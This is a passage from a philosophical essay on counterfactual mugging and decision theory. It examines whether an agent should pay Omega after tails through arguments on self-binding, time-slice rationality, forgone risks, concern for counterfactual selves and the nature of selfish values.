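Each act appears in only one term, so the agent can find the best plan by maximizing each term separately. If it then sees a coin land tails, updating removes the heads term and raises the weight on the tails term from *p*(tails) to one. Multiplying a term by a positive number doesn't change which act makes it largest, so the best act is still the one the agent planned.

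Suppose, for example, that the agent can choose between $30 and $20 if a fair coin lands heads, and between $8 and $5 if it lands tails. The best plan is to take $30 on heads and $8 on tails, which is worth ½ × 30 + ½ × 8 = $19. After seeing tails, the agent compares $8 with $5 and takes $8, as planned. (The same reasoning works when an observation leaves several possibilities open. The utility in each term is then an average over those possibilities, weighted by their probabilities given the observation.)

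In the mugging, the heads payoff depends on what the agent does on tails:

EU = ½ × *u*(heads, *a*(tails)) + ½ × *u*(tails, *a*(tails))

Paying makes the first term 5,000 and the second −50, while refusing makes both zero. The agent can't maximise the terms separately, because the same act appears in both. Updating removes the first term, which was the only reason to pay.

Planning ahead and choosing at the time lead to the same acts whenever what an agent does in one situation doesn't affect her payoff in another. Everyday experience therefore can't show which one she should follow when they lead to different acts. Someone who keeps her plans in ordinary life may be deferring to her earlier self, or she may just be doing what is best at each step, which is also what she planned.

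### Would the agent rewrite itself?

A second argument for paying is that an agent able to rewrite its own program before Omega makes its prediction would turn itself into one that pays. That would raise its expected winnings from nothing to $4,950, so it would pay any smaller amount to make the change. It seems odd to recommend a decision procedure that an agent using it would pay to replace. This argument doesn't rely on any duty to one's earlier self.

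The argument is stronger when commitments cost money. Suppose the agent can't rewrite itself, but a lawyer will charge it $500 for a contract that makes refusing to pay Omega too expensive. With the contract, the agent gets $9,500 on heads and loses $600 on tails. An agent that pays Omega without needing a contract gets $10,000 on heads and loses $100 on tails, so it is $500 better off either way.

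Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher quoted in Anthony DiGiovanni's post on updateless decision theory, makes a similar argument about Parfit's hitchhiker. In that problem, a driver will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only if he predicts the traveller will pay him when they reach the city. Carlsmith says that in the desert he would want to set up a bomb that would blow off his arm if he didn't pay in the city. He asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay.

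Although we usually want better-informed people to decide for us, the earlier self wants to bind a later self that has the same aims and knows more. Learning that the coin landed tails would lead the later self to refuse to pay, and Omega would foresee that refusal when making its prediction.

This shows that it is good to be a payer before the toss. It doesn't follow that paying is rational, because it can be rational to make oneself irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* retells an example of Derek Parfit's in which a robber orders a man called Moe to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children. Moe expects the robber to kill them all even if he obeys, so he takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational. He says that he loves his children and asks the robber to kill them. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber's only sensible course is to leave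 before the police arrive. Taking the drug was rational, but what Moe says under its influence is not, even though it helps to save his children.

Someone who thinks paying is rational could answer that we should judge a way of deciding by how well agents that use it do overall. Someone who refuses to pay judges each act by what it brings about once the agent has to choose. Moe's case shows that these standards can conflict, but not which is the right standard of rationality. Only an agent that hasn't rewritten itself still has to decide, since one that has will pay. Once the coin has landed tails, it is too late for the agent to benefit from rewriting itself.

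### Two selves with different evidence

The demanding premise treats the earlier and later selves as partners in one project. Brian Hedden argues instead, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, that when we assess rationality, the relation between two time-slices of one person (the person at two particular times) is not importantly different from the relation between time-slices of two different people.

Lenman's review *Reasons without Humans* identifies two central claims in Hedden's book on the subject. One is that every requirement of rationality concerns what a person is like at a single time. The other is that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role in your thinking as your beliefs about other people's attitudes. On this view, if you planned yesterday to pay Omega, that plan matters today only as a friend's plan for you would.

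Hedden's view also conflicts with the principle that you should get your new probabilities by updating your old ones, which links your beliefs at different times. This conflict doesn't help the case for paying, because an agent that trusts Omega and hears that the coin landed tails has good evidence for tails now, whatever it believed yesterday.

DiGiovanni uses Hedden's view to argue against updatelessness. His example is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Before the player looks, she would like to be someone who takes one box. Once she has looked, she is certain what the boxes contain, and taking both gets her more. Her earlier and later selves may together do worse than they could have. DiGiovanni holds that this alone doesn't show that either made a mistake, because the loss results from two agents' decisions and neither fully controls it. The later self is choosing one act, not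 a sequence of acts, and she should choose the act that is best from her current perspective.

DiGiovanni accepts that an earlier self who can bind the later one should do so, and points out that you don't need an updateless theory to see why. But intending that your later self will do something doesn't bind it or oblige it to comply, just as declaring your support for a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

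Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows that it can be hard even to form an intention to do something you expect to have no reason to do. A billionaire will give you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You will have the money hours before you are due to drink, and you needn't drink to keep it. If you can see that you will then have no reason to drink, you probably can't intend to. An agent that expects to refuse to pay if the coin lands tails has the same difficulty planning to pay.

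A more general objection is that we can't act rationally without sticking to our intentions. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Reasons without Persons* gives the example of finishing a degree, which requires some stable commitment to a field of study. DiGiovanni answers that in the vast majority of cases, either we learn nothing relevant between forming an intention and acting on it, or forming the intention already settled what we would do. That seems right about the degree, since a student halfway through usually still has good reason to finish. People also save effort by not reopening every decision, which is a reason to make a habit of keeping plans but hardly a reason to hand over $100 when one can see that the money will do no good.

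DiGiovanni accepts that the player in Newcomb's problem and her earlier self both want the million dollars. But this shared goal gives the later self no reason to take only one box, because she can't make it any more likely that the money is there. If anyone is at fault, it is the earlier self, who failed to bind her. One could object that she is choosing a policy, and that taking one box is the better policy. DiGiovanni replies that it is better only from the perspective of someone who doesn't know what is in the boxes. Saying that she should adopt that perspective assumes that updatelessness is correct.

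He answers Carlsmith with a comparison. Your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, meets you and the driver in the city. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. Nobody would ask why she doesn't just burn it. The comparison is effective, but it leaves out the prediction. If the driver had rescued you only because he foresaw that your mother would burn the $5, some people would think that she should burn it, because you would have died if she were the kind of person who refuses. Others would still see a pointless waste, since you are already safe. So the comparison helps to show that it doesn't matter whether the payer is the same person as the traveller, but it does not help resolve the dispute about predictors.

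DiGiovanni accepts that it might be useful to convince oneself of updatelessness in advance. But he worries that people who only think they have committed themselves will pay without getting the benefit, because they could have decided otherwise. This worry seems misplaced if Omega's predictions are very reliable, because Omega rewards people on heads if they would in fact pay on tails, whether or not anything forces them to. The worry has more force when no earlier self could have wanted the commitment, which DiGiovanni says is the case in some puzzles about one's own existence and about logical facts.

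Even if Hedden is right, it doesn't follow that the agent should refuse, because two people with the same values often have good reason to carry out each other's plans. If a charity's director tells an employee to pay Omega on tails, the employee can't dismiss the instruction just because the director is someone else. To justify refusing, she would have to argue that she now knows the coin landed tails and should judge her act by what she knows. DiGiovanni also makes this further claim when he says that selves with different evidence have no privileged perspective on which they can all agree. His case for refusing depends more on that claim than on whether a person at two times counts as two agents.

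Wolfgang Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* gives some independent support for treating later selves like other people. It discusses a case of Arif Ahmed's in which a causal agent's choices depart from its plans even though it learns nothing new between choices. The agent faces a version of Newcomb's problem in which the open box is empty and the closed box holds $100 only if the predictor expected the agent to leave the open box. Before finding out what it has won, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 if correct and loses $75 if not, while a bet that it was wrong wins $75 if correct and loses $25 if not. The agent is almost certain that the predictor is right.

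The agent should therefore bet on the predictor when the time comes. Knowing this, it can take only the closed box and expect $125 in total. But taking both boxes and betting against the predictor would have earned it $50 more, whatever the closed box contains.

| What the agent does | Closed box holds $100 | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box, bets that the prediction was right | $125 | −$75 |
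| Takes both boxes, bets that the prediction was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Ahmed uses the case against causal decision theory. Schwarz replies that the agent never gets to choose both acts at once. Two prisoners who betray each other would each have done better if both had stayed silent, but neither could choose for both. Likewise, an agent that can control only its present act has no reason to choose as if it controlled the whole plan. The reply casts doubt on the assumption that a plan's value must carry over to each of its parts. An evidential agent needn't accept this reply, because it doesn't judge its acts only by what they cause.

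According to a reader of DiGiovanni's post, the view implies that in counterfactual mugging, the agent cares about its later self in both branches before the toss. The later self who sees tails doesn't care about the other branch, so it refuses to pay. On this account, the two selves disagree because they care about different things, whereas DiGiovanni thinks they disagree because they have different evidence.

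### Counting risks already borne

An agent can also stay consistent by updating fully while still letting the branch that didn't happen affect its preferences. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defended this idea for agents that don't maximise expected utility. He wrote about attitudes to risk, and his cases don't involve predictors.

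Lotito uses an example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa to explain the problem. You draw a ball from an urn of 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball wins a fixed prize. If you draw a white ball, you choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Before the draw, your prospects depend on what an orange ball pays.

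| An orange ball pays | If you plan to take the certain $1 million | If you plan to take the gamble | What most people prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% of $1 million, 1% of nothing | The certain $1 million |
| Nothing | 11% chance of $1 million, 89% of nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, 90% of nothing | The gamble |

This pattern, known as the Allais paradox, is inconsistent with maximising expected utility, because the orange prize contributes equally to both plans and so should not affect which is better. It also seems to lead you to break your plans. Once you have drawn a white ball, you face the same choice in both games. If you ignore what an orange ball would have paid, you will choose the same way in both games and so go against your plan in one of them.

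Machina replied that you needn't ignore the 89 percent chance that didn't happen. The inconsistency arises only if you treat what remains of a decision as a new problem, an assumption he called *consequentialism* (not the moral theory of the same name). In a passage that Lotito quotes, he suggests that a risk one has run is gone in the sense of "consumed (or 'borne')" but not irrelevant. After drawing a white ball, you can still compare the complete gambles in the table, including that 89 percent chance. You will then take the certain million in the first game and the gamble in the second, as you planned.

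*Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* (Wakker 1997) retells another of his examples, which makes this attitude seem natural. A mother has one treat to give to either Abigail or Benjamin. She would be equally happy for either to have it, but thinks tossing a coin is fairer than choosing. Abigail wins. Benjamin then asks for another toss, since his mother has just shown that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat. She refuses, and it seems reasonable for her to say that he has already had his chance.

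An agent in the mugging could treat its coin in the same way. It would know that the coin landed tails, but it would judge paying as part of a gamble that had an even chance of bringing $10,000. It would prefer that gamble to one worth nothing, so it would pay. Wakker points out that an expected utility maximiser can normally ignore events that didn't happen. In Raiffa's urn, the orange prize is the same whatever you do after drawing a white ball, so it would add the same amount to both options. But Omega's prize on heads depends on what the agent does on tails, so forgone branches can matter even to an agent with an ordinary attitude to risk.

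If possibilities that never came about still count, decisions become very hard to make. As Wakker says, a choice made now then depends on everything that might have happened in the past. Machina suggested that people can ignore old possibilities whose effects have faded, but that is little help to an agent that Omega asks to pay because of a coin toss long ago.

Agents might also give themselves credit for things they never did. Wakker imagines someone who prefers an even chance of *X* or *Y* to getting either for certain. A coin toss sends her to one of two places, and in each she can take *X*, take *Y* or toss again. She takes *X* and says this is as good as an even chance, because she would have taken *Y* in the other place. Wakker recognises that readers may dismiss such "vacuous promises" as irrelevant, but he thinks anyone who accepts resolute choice must accept that they count. The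 mugging is less open to this complaint, because what the agent would have received on heads depends on Omega's prediction and not on the agent's word.

The mother's case may also owe its appeal to fairness. Wakker thinks it reflects her concern for equity, not her attitude to risk. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, think similar questions about consistency arise for fairness. But even if they do, Abigail is a real child who won a fair toss and could lose the treat in another. When Omega's coin lands tails, perhaps nobody loses anything if the agent keeps its $100.

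Whether an agent should let forgone risks count may depend on what it ultimately wants. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) distinguishes between valuing a gamble in its own right and valuing it only for its possible outcomes. It argues that if people value gambles in their own right, their choices over time can't show that they are irrational. So an agent that still values having had a good chance of $10,000 can pay Omega without error. An agent that values the gamble only for the money has nothing left to value in it after tails, and Machina's argument gives it no reason to pay.

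## Can concern for the self who saw the other result justify paying?

An agent that wants only money for itself gains nothing by paying after tails. It might still pay if it also wanted the self who would have seen heads to do well. On this view, counterfactual mugging tests what an agent cares about rather than how it makes decisions, so two people can answer Omega differently without disagreeing about rationality.

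### Losing interest in the other self

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, seems to have given the fullest defence of this view. He thinks the apparent disagreement between evidential and updateless decision theory is better explained as a difference in preferences. He imagines a creature that pursues its goals rationally every day but acquires new ones each midnight. It wants to make art on Monday and to spread happiness on Tuesday. On Monday, the creature would prevent the change if it could. But once Tuesday comes, it has no special reason to go back to making art, and it isn't irrational to ignore Monday's project.

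Christiano thinks people change in much the same way when they learn something. Suppose that at seven he thinks a bell is equally likely to ring or stay silent at eight. If one of his two possible future selves has to stub his toe, he doesn't mind whether it's the one who hears the bell or the one who hears silence. Just after the bell rings, he would much rather it were the one who heard silence.

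One could object that Christiano's preferences never changed, because he always cared about what happens to him and at eight he found out what that was. Christiano replies with a case in which someone duplicates him at seven and sends the copies to two cities, and the bell will ring in only one of them. Just before the duplication, he knows there will be two Pauls and cares about both. After the bell, the copy who heard it cares far more about himself than about the other. Both copies are real, so he hasn't discovered that one of them was only a possibility. One can still insist that he always cared about "the real me", but Christiano thinks this makes no difference, because the meaning of "the real me" has then changed instead of his preferences.

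He applies the idea to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. In his version, the small box holds $1,000, and the big one holds $10,000 only if the predictor expects the player to leave the small box regardless of what she sees in the big one. A player who sees an empty big box stops caring about the versions of herself who see a full one, so she takes the $1,000. In the mugging, the agent would stop caring about its other self on learning that the coin landed tails.

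The mugging may even suit this account better than Christiano's own example. As one of his readers pointed out, a player who leaves the small box makes it more likely that there are versions of her who see a full box, but she doesn't make those versions any richer. In the mugging, the coin alone determines whether there is a self who sees heads, and a policy of paying makes that self $10,000 richer. But Christiano's player can protect herself by not looking at the boxes. Nesov's agent can't avoid learning the result, because Omega asks for money only on tails, so the request reveals it.

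Christiano accepts that it would be worth giving something up in advance to stop one's values from narrowing. If an agent's values were about to change at random into one of two sets, it would do better to have a suitable mixture of both. But an agent whose concern has already narrowed, like Tuesday's creature, has no reason to reverse the change just because its earlier self would have given something up to prevent it.

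In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni judges each choice from the chooser's present perspective. Paying can be right even by that standard, because someone who sees tails will judge that paying is best if she now cares enough about the self who sees heads. Her reason doesn't depend on loyalty to her earlier self.

### Putting the concern where it can count

Because heads has probability zero once the agent has updated, the concern has to enter the value of what the agent does on tails. Let λ be the weight that an agent on tails gives to a dollar its other self would have received, compared with a dollar of its own. Refusing is worth nothing, and

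U(pay) = −100 + λ × 10,000

This formula treats the $10,000 as part of the agent's actual situation. Even on tails, it can be true that Omega would have paid if the coin had landed heads. An agent with a positive λ prefers a world where that is true, even when it is certain that the coin landed tails.

Many theorists would reject such a preference. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, use "ethical actualism" for the assumption that only the actual world matters, so that what could have happened makes no difference to how good things are. They quote the philosopher John Broome, who asks how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does. They think such things often do affect value. Suppose two patients have an equal claim to a hospital's only kidney, and the one who doesn't get it dies. Most of us think this is less bad if the hospital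 held a fair lottery, because the patient who died had a chance. Richard Jeffrey's theory ranks propositions by how desirable it would be for them to be true. Bradley and Stefánsson extend it to propositions about what would have happened, and in the extended theory someone who prefers the lottery can be consistent.

This makes room for λ but doesn't give much reason to adopt it. The lottery matters because of how it treats a patient who actually existed and died, whereas the agent in the mugging has to value a benefit that nobody received. Bradley and Stefánsson also distinguish ethical actualism from separability, the idea that how good things would be under one condition doesn't depend on how they would be under another. The kidney lottery is a counterexample to separability, because a patient's death is less bad if he would have lived had the draw gone differently. The formula for λ keeps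 separability, since it adds a sum for heads to a sum for tails. One can therefore accept everything they say about lotteries and still think that Omega's $10,000 counts for nothing after tails.

A result from statistics suggests that an agent with such values need not be incoherent. Some researchers judge a medical decision partly by what would have happened under a different one. A doctor might, for example, think it worse to kill a patient with a new drug than to let him die by withholding it. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) prove that such preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for maximising expected utility, as long as each option's description includes all of its potential outcomes. The same preferences can violate the axioms if the description includes only what actually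 happened.

Their unrealised outcomes come from other decisions rather than from another result of a coin toss, but the same approach works for the mugging. If each option is a pair of results, one for heads and one for tails, the agent can coherently prefer ($10,000, −$100) to ($0, $0). Someone who looks only at the money will instead think the agent prefers losing $100 to losing nothing.

But showing that λ can be consistent doesn't show that anyone should have it. Koch and colleagues discuss a game of Russian roulette in which one gun kills with probability 1/6 and another with probability 1/7. A critic of their approach had constructed a utility function that recommends the first gun because it gives only half as much credit for a life saved by choosing the second. They reply that the same numbers could make sense for a judge who sets bail. Bail might slightly reduce arrests overall but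 cause some people to be rearrested who otherwise wouldn't be, and the judge might mind the harm she causes more than the harm she fails to prevent. So a utility function that is absurd for choosing a gun can still be reasonable for setting bail.

The formula also assumes that the agent treats its own act as bearing on what Omega would have done. An evidential agent can, because its paying is strong evidence that Omega would have predicted payment on heads. If Omega is right with probability *r*, paying raises the probability that the other self would have been rewarded from 1 − *r* to *r*, so the agent pays when λ is above 0.01/(2*r* − 1). If Omega is right 90 percent of the time, the threshold is 0.0125. A causal agent thinks its present act can't affect what Omega would have predicted, so it refuses even if it cares about the other self as much as itself. Christiano's claim is about evidential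 and updateless agents. To pay, a causal agent would need to change more than its values, unless it values having a generous policy for its own sake.

### How much concern does it take?

With a perfect predictor and Nesov's stakes, paying is justified if the agent values a dollar for its other self at more than one cent of its own money. Many people care that much about strangers, so paying seems to require very little concern for the other self.

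Wei Dai suggested a version in which the prize is $101 instead of $10,000. The agent now pays only if −100 + 101λ is positive, which requires λ to be above 100/101, or about 0.99. An updateless agent still pays, because before the toss the policy is worth 0.5 × 101 − 0.5 × 100, or 50 cents. Dai raised the case to allow for someone who cares about the other self, but less than about herself. Such a person may pay when the prize is $10,000 and refuse when it is $101, as many of us probably would.

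A fair coin hides a further difference. Let *p* be the probability of heads, *R* the prize and *c* the amount Omega asks for. Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

*pR* − (1 − *p*)*c*

Dividing by 1 − *p* doesn't change whether this is positive, and it gives

−*c* + [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × *R*

This is the formula for U(pay), with *p*/(1 − *p*) in place of λ. An agent that sees tails will therefore do what it would have planned before the flip, whatever the stakes, if λ equals the prior odds of heads to tails. For a fair coin these odds are 1, so weighting the other self by the odds is the same as giving it equal weight. The two weightings differ when the coin is biased, as the table shows for a request of $100.

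| Chance of heads | Prize | Value of planning to pay | Value of paying after tails, with λ = 1 | Value of paying after tails, with λ = prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10,000 | +$4,950 | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| 50% | $101 | +$0.50 | +$1 | +$1 |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | −$89.90 | +$9,900 | −$89.99 |
| 90% | $20 | +$8 | −$80 | +$80 |

In both the third and last rows, an agent that cares equally about both selves acts against the plan it would have made, paying in the third and refusing in the last. To follow its plan in the last row, it has to care more than five times as much about its other self as about itself. Weighting the selves by their prior odds is enough, because the other self then counts nine times as much.

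The same method works for more than two possible results. If the agent has observed *t*, it multiplies the utility in each branch *b* by *P*(*b*)/*P*(*t*) and adds up the products. The total is the policy's original expected utility divided by *P*(*t*). Since *P*(*t*) is the same for every policy, the ranking of policies doesn't change.

### Has the prior returned under another name?

One objection to these weights is that the agent claimed to be paying because it cares about someone, but how much it cares depends on how likely that someone was. In the last row, the self on heads counts nine times as much as the self on tails only because the coin was more likely to land heads, not because she is nine times as needy or nine times as much like the agent. We don't usually care more about people because they were more likely to exist or to have good luck.

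Christiano's account suggests a reply. Before the toss, the agent cared about its possible selves in proportion to their probability, as anyone with expected utilities does when the future is uncertain. An agent whose values don't narrow keeps those proportions after seeing the result. This explains the factor of nine, but it relies on the prior, so it has the same problem as the updateless rule when there is no suitable earlier state of mind. If the sky has always been blue, or the coin is a digit of π, the agent has no obvious earlier odds on which to base its concern.

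The agent must also decide which other selves to include. The formula for U(pay) includes only one, the self who would have seen heads. But if possible selves matter, so does the one who would have met No-mega and collected $10,000 for being someone who refuses to pay. The agent needs a weight for that self and for every other self whose outcome depends on its policy, and a complete list of these weights looks very much like a prior.

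The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who wants to derive all the updateless answers from concern alone and thinks this avoids choosing a prior. It doesn't apply to someone whose weights don't follow the odds, such as someone who cares about her other selves half as much as about herself, whatever the coin's odds. But then she can't claim that her concern makes her earlier and later choices agree.

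The LessWrong user cousin_it devised an argument that can be used against her. Suppose that before the toss she can bet on Omega's coin at even odds. In the $101 game, an agent that will pay Omega can bet $100.50 on tails. On heads it receives $101 and loses the bet, and on tails it wins the bet and pays $100, so it ends up 50 cents ahead either way. Someone with a λ of 0.5 can't get this sure gain, since Omega foresees that she would refuse to pay. With Nesov's original stakes, a bet of $5,050 on tails guarantees a payer $4,950. The bet exchanges dollars on tails for dollars on heads at the coin's odds, so an agent whose weights differ from those odds will miss some sure gains of this kind.

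The argument only works if the agent knows about the game beforehand, as Chris Leong, another LessWrong user, objected. An agent that knew beforehand could also commit itself to paying. Nesov's agent doesn't know beforehand, and it has made no bet. Even an agent that had made the bet would end up with $100 more if it refused to pay after the coin landed tails.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, quoted in *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, Christiano agrees that the dispute over updatelessness is largely semantic. That is a fair description when λ equals the prior odds, since the agent then pays exactly when an updateless agent with the same view of its act would. With any other weight, the two agents disagree at some stakes about whether to hand over the money.

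### Concern for a person and concern for a world

The formula for λ is about money for oneself, which mixes two kinds of concern. To separate them, suppose that Omega uses medicine instead of money. On tails, it asks you for a dose that would save one patient. On heads, it would have saved a hundred patients if it had predicted that you would hand over the dose. You want as many people as possible to live, and you don't care who saves them.

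You now need no special attachment to your other self, because you care about the hundred patients recovering and not about which of you sees it. You may already care about these patients, since they could also exist and be just as ill on tails. If you hand over the dose, they stay ill and one more patient dies. To think this worthwhile, you have to care about how they would have fared if the coin had landed heads. If λ now measures your concern for the heads world rather than for your other self, so that a life saved there counts λ times as much as a life actually saved, you hand over the dose when −1 + 100λ is positive. The threshold is again 0.01.

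Copies in two cities raise the opposite problem. Suppose that you can give up $1 so that your copy in the other city gets $2. If you want money for yourself, you have to care about another person to justify the trade, but that person exists. If you would spend the money on good causes, the concerns you already have justify it. Christiano says he would make this trade both before and after learning which city he was in, since his copy can spend the money as well as he can.

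Christiano thinks even an altruist's preferences are ambiguous when there is only one city and one bell. Once the bell has rung, she may or may not still care about the people in a world that never came about, where it stayed silent. He thinks a rational mind could work either way, though most people are at least drawn to caring only about people in the actual world. Intuitions also vary with the source of the uncertainty. If the bell depended on chance, we can imagine similar people on distant planets for whom it didn't ring. They are harder to imagine if it was logically impossible for the bell to stay silent.

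Christiano reports that his altruistic concern extends to worlds that seem not to exist, but his concern for his own experiences does not. So he would presumably hand over the medicine and might well keep his $100. He is tentatively comfortable with updateless decision theory for this reason. His justification rests partly on his values and partly on his doubt about whether his world is the real one or he is only a possibility that someone in the real world is thinking about. An agent with that doubt still gives heads a nonzero probability, so it has kept some of the uncertainty that updating was meant to remove.

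An altruist who thinks that only the actual world matters can refuse to hand over the dose without being callous, because she is saving a patient who would otherwise die. Someone who hands it over has to tell that patient that a hundred others would have lived if a coin had landed differently. Handing over the dose is harder to defend than giving up $100 of one's own, which suggests that paying in Nesov's case is appealing partly because the agent sacrifices only its own interests.

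### When paying needs no concern for anyone else

In the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*, which Leong and cousin_it thought of independently, Omega asks you for $100 whichever way the coin lands. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid if the coin had landed the other way.

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
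| Pay only on heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

An agent that always pays gets $9,900 for certain, and one that never pays gets nothing. Leong first took this as strong support for paying in the original mugging. It seemed to show that an agent can do worse, even in its actual branch, by considering only the possibilities that fit its evidence.

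A commenter objected that you can have a selfish reason to pay even if you are certain the coin landed tails and care only about the self who saw tails. You may not know what you would have done on heads, but you would have reasoned in much the same way. Your paying now is therefore evidence that you would have paid then, and hence that Omega is about to give you $10,000. If paying makes it more likely, by an amount *d*, that you would have paid on heads, then paying is worth 10,000*d* − 100 dollars to you, which is positive when *d* is more than one percent.

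This reasoning fails in the original mugging because Omega gives no reward on tails there. Leong accepted that someone could pay in the new game and refuse in the original without inconsistency.

He tried to weaken the link between the two answers by having Omega ask for $200 on tails and $100 on heads. An agent might then pay the smaller sum and not the larger, so it can't assume it would do the same in both cases. But the link doesn't have to be perfect. With a prize of $10,000, paying $200 is worthwhile if it raises the probability of payment on heads by more than two percentage points.

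If there is no link, or the agent is a causal one that ignores it, refusing on tails leaves the agent $100 richer whatever it would have done on heads. Concern for the other self can then replace the link as a reason to pay, provided the agent counts the other self's reward as an effect of its payment. If both selves have a λ above 0.01, each pays for the other's sake and ends up with $9,900. Cousin_it thought this showed that caring agents are more rational, because he could think of no case in which an agent that doesn't care is certain to do better.

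Too much concern for each other can leave both selves worse off. Suppose the prize is only $60, and each self values the other's dollars twice as much as its own. Each then values paying at −100 + 2 × 60, or $20, so both pay and each loses $40. If they had ignored each other, they would have kept their money. Too little concern can also hurt them. If the prize is $150 and each values the other's dollars half as much as its own (λ = 0.5), each values paying at −$25, so both refuse and each misses a gain of $50.

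The two selves can avoid both kinds of mistake in games like this only if their weights multiply to one. If the self who saw tails counts the other's dollars at three times its own, the self who saw heads has to count the other's dollars at a third of its own. Weights set by the prior odds always multiply to one, but so do many other pairs. The two selves therefore have a reason to agree on a rate of exchange, but the game doesn't show that the rate should be the odds of the coin.

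### Changing desires instead of the decision rule

If concern for the other self can justify paying, one might keep causal decision theory and change what agents want. Wolfgang Schwarz makes such a proposal in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He grants that purely selfish causal agents often do badly when dealing with copies and blackmailers, but says that anyone designing an agent for a world like ours could give it different desires and still have it choose by the expected effects of its acts.

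His main example is a prisoner's dilemma between a woman called Twinky and her clone. If both confess, each gets five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. A selfish Twinky confesses, because that shortens her own sentence whatever her clone does. But if she cares about her clone's years in prison as much as her own, she compares the totals. If the clone stays silent, the total is two years if Twinky stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is therefore never worse, and Twinky can choose it by ordinary causal reasoning.

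This doesn't carry over to the mugging. Twinky's clone is in a real prison, and Twinky's choice affects how long she stays there. After tails, there is nobody for an ordinary altruist to help by paying Omega. *On Functional Decision Theory* doesn't discuss counterfactual mugging, but it says that the caring causal agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, whether or not the boxes are transparent. Schwarz isn't troubled by this, since he thinks such situations practically never arise. But his kind of concern gives no reason to pay Omega, which is a problem for someone who thinks paying is right.

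Another of his examples comes closer. Donald faces a blackmailer who will reveal his secret unless he pays. Caring about others won't help him, but a strong sense of pride will, because he would then rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than give in. A causal agent could pay Omega for a similar reason, if it took enough pride in being the sort of agent that pays. If it values this at *k* dollars, paying is worth *k* − 100, so it pays whenever *k* is above 100.

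An agent that pays out of pride needs no view about Omega's prediction or about worlds that never came about, but it also ignores what its other self would have received on heads. With a *k* of 150, it would pay $100 whether the prize was $10,000 or $1. Its designer could make the agent feel pride only when paying was a good policy, given the prize and the odds, but would first have to do the updateless calculation to work out when that was.

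## Can selfish values extend to other selves?

An agent that pays Omega out of concern for its other self has to care about someone who saw the coin land the other way. Whether a selfish agent can do this depends on what "selfish" means, even though the word seems to rule it out. People use it for several kinds of preference that lead to the same choices in ordinary life but to different choices when other selves are involved.

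### What "me" refers to

*Indexical values* are preferences that refer to "me", "here" or "now", so what they favour depends on who holds them and when. "Give me the chocolate" expresses an indexical preference, but "Give the chocolate to Alice" does not, even when Alice says it, because Bob could hold the same preference and want the same outcome.

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, gives the example of two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong". They share a principle, but if they live in different countries, they want different things. Two perfect copies of a selfish person are in the same position. Both think "everything to me!", but each copy wants the gains to go to itself rather than to the other.

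Suppose a machine copies a selfish woman in her sleep, and the two copies wake up in room 1 and room 2, neither knowing which room she is in. Someone will deliver either one chocolate to room 1 or two chocolates to room 2. A copy who thinks she is equally likely to be in either room expects, on average, half a chocolate from the delivery to room 1 and one chocolate from the delivery to room 2, so she prefers the delivery to room 2. If she then reads the number on her door and learns that she is in room 1, she prefers the delivery to room 1.

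Her beliefs have changed, but only about which room she is in. She already knew that there was one copy in each room and what each delivery would bring. The two outcomes are the same as before, but she now ranks them the other way round. If her utility function assigns numbers to outcomes described without the word "me", it has changed too. A woman with a fixed preference for the person in room 1, whoever that was, would have wanted the same delivery before and after reading the door.

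### Dai's three selfish agents

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai asks how to build an agent that cares more about itself than about others. He hopes that designs for artificial agents will help explain human selfishness, and he finds three that might work.

One design makes utility depend on what the agent perceives. Dai's example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no computer could run. A commenter thought this design explained human selfishness well enough, since each of us is connected only to our own nervous system and feels only our own pleasures and pains.

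In another design, the utility function depends on the state of the world but includes a detailed description of the agent from the start. The agent then favours whoever fits the description, and its values never change.

In the remaining design, the agent starts out caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. After enough observations, it may care only about itself.

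| Agent | Whom it favours | What it does when Omega asks |
|---|---|---|
| Perception-based | Whoever has its own experiences | Refuses, because it will never experience the prize |
| Fixed-description, choosing by its prior | Whoever fits the description, in any branch | Pays, if the self on heads also fits |
| Narrowing | Whoever has made all the same observations | Refuses, because the self on heads didn't see tails |

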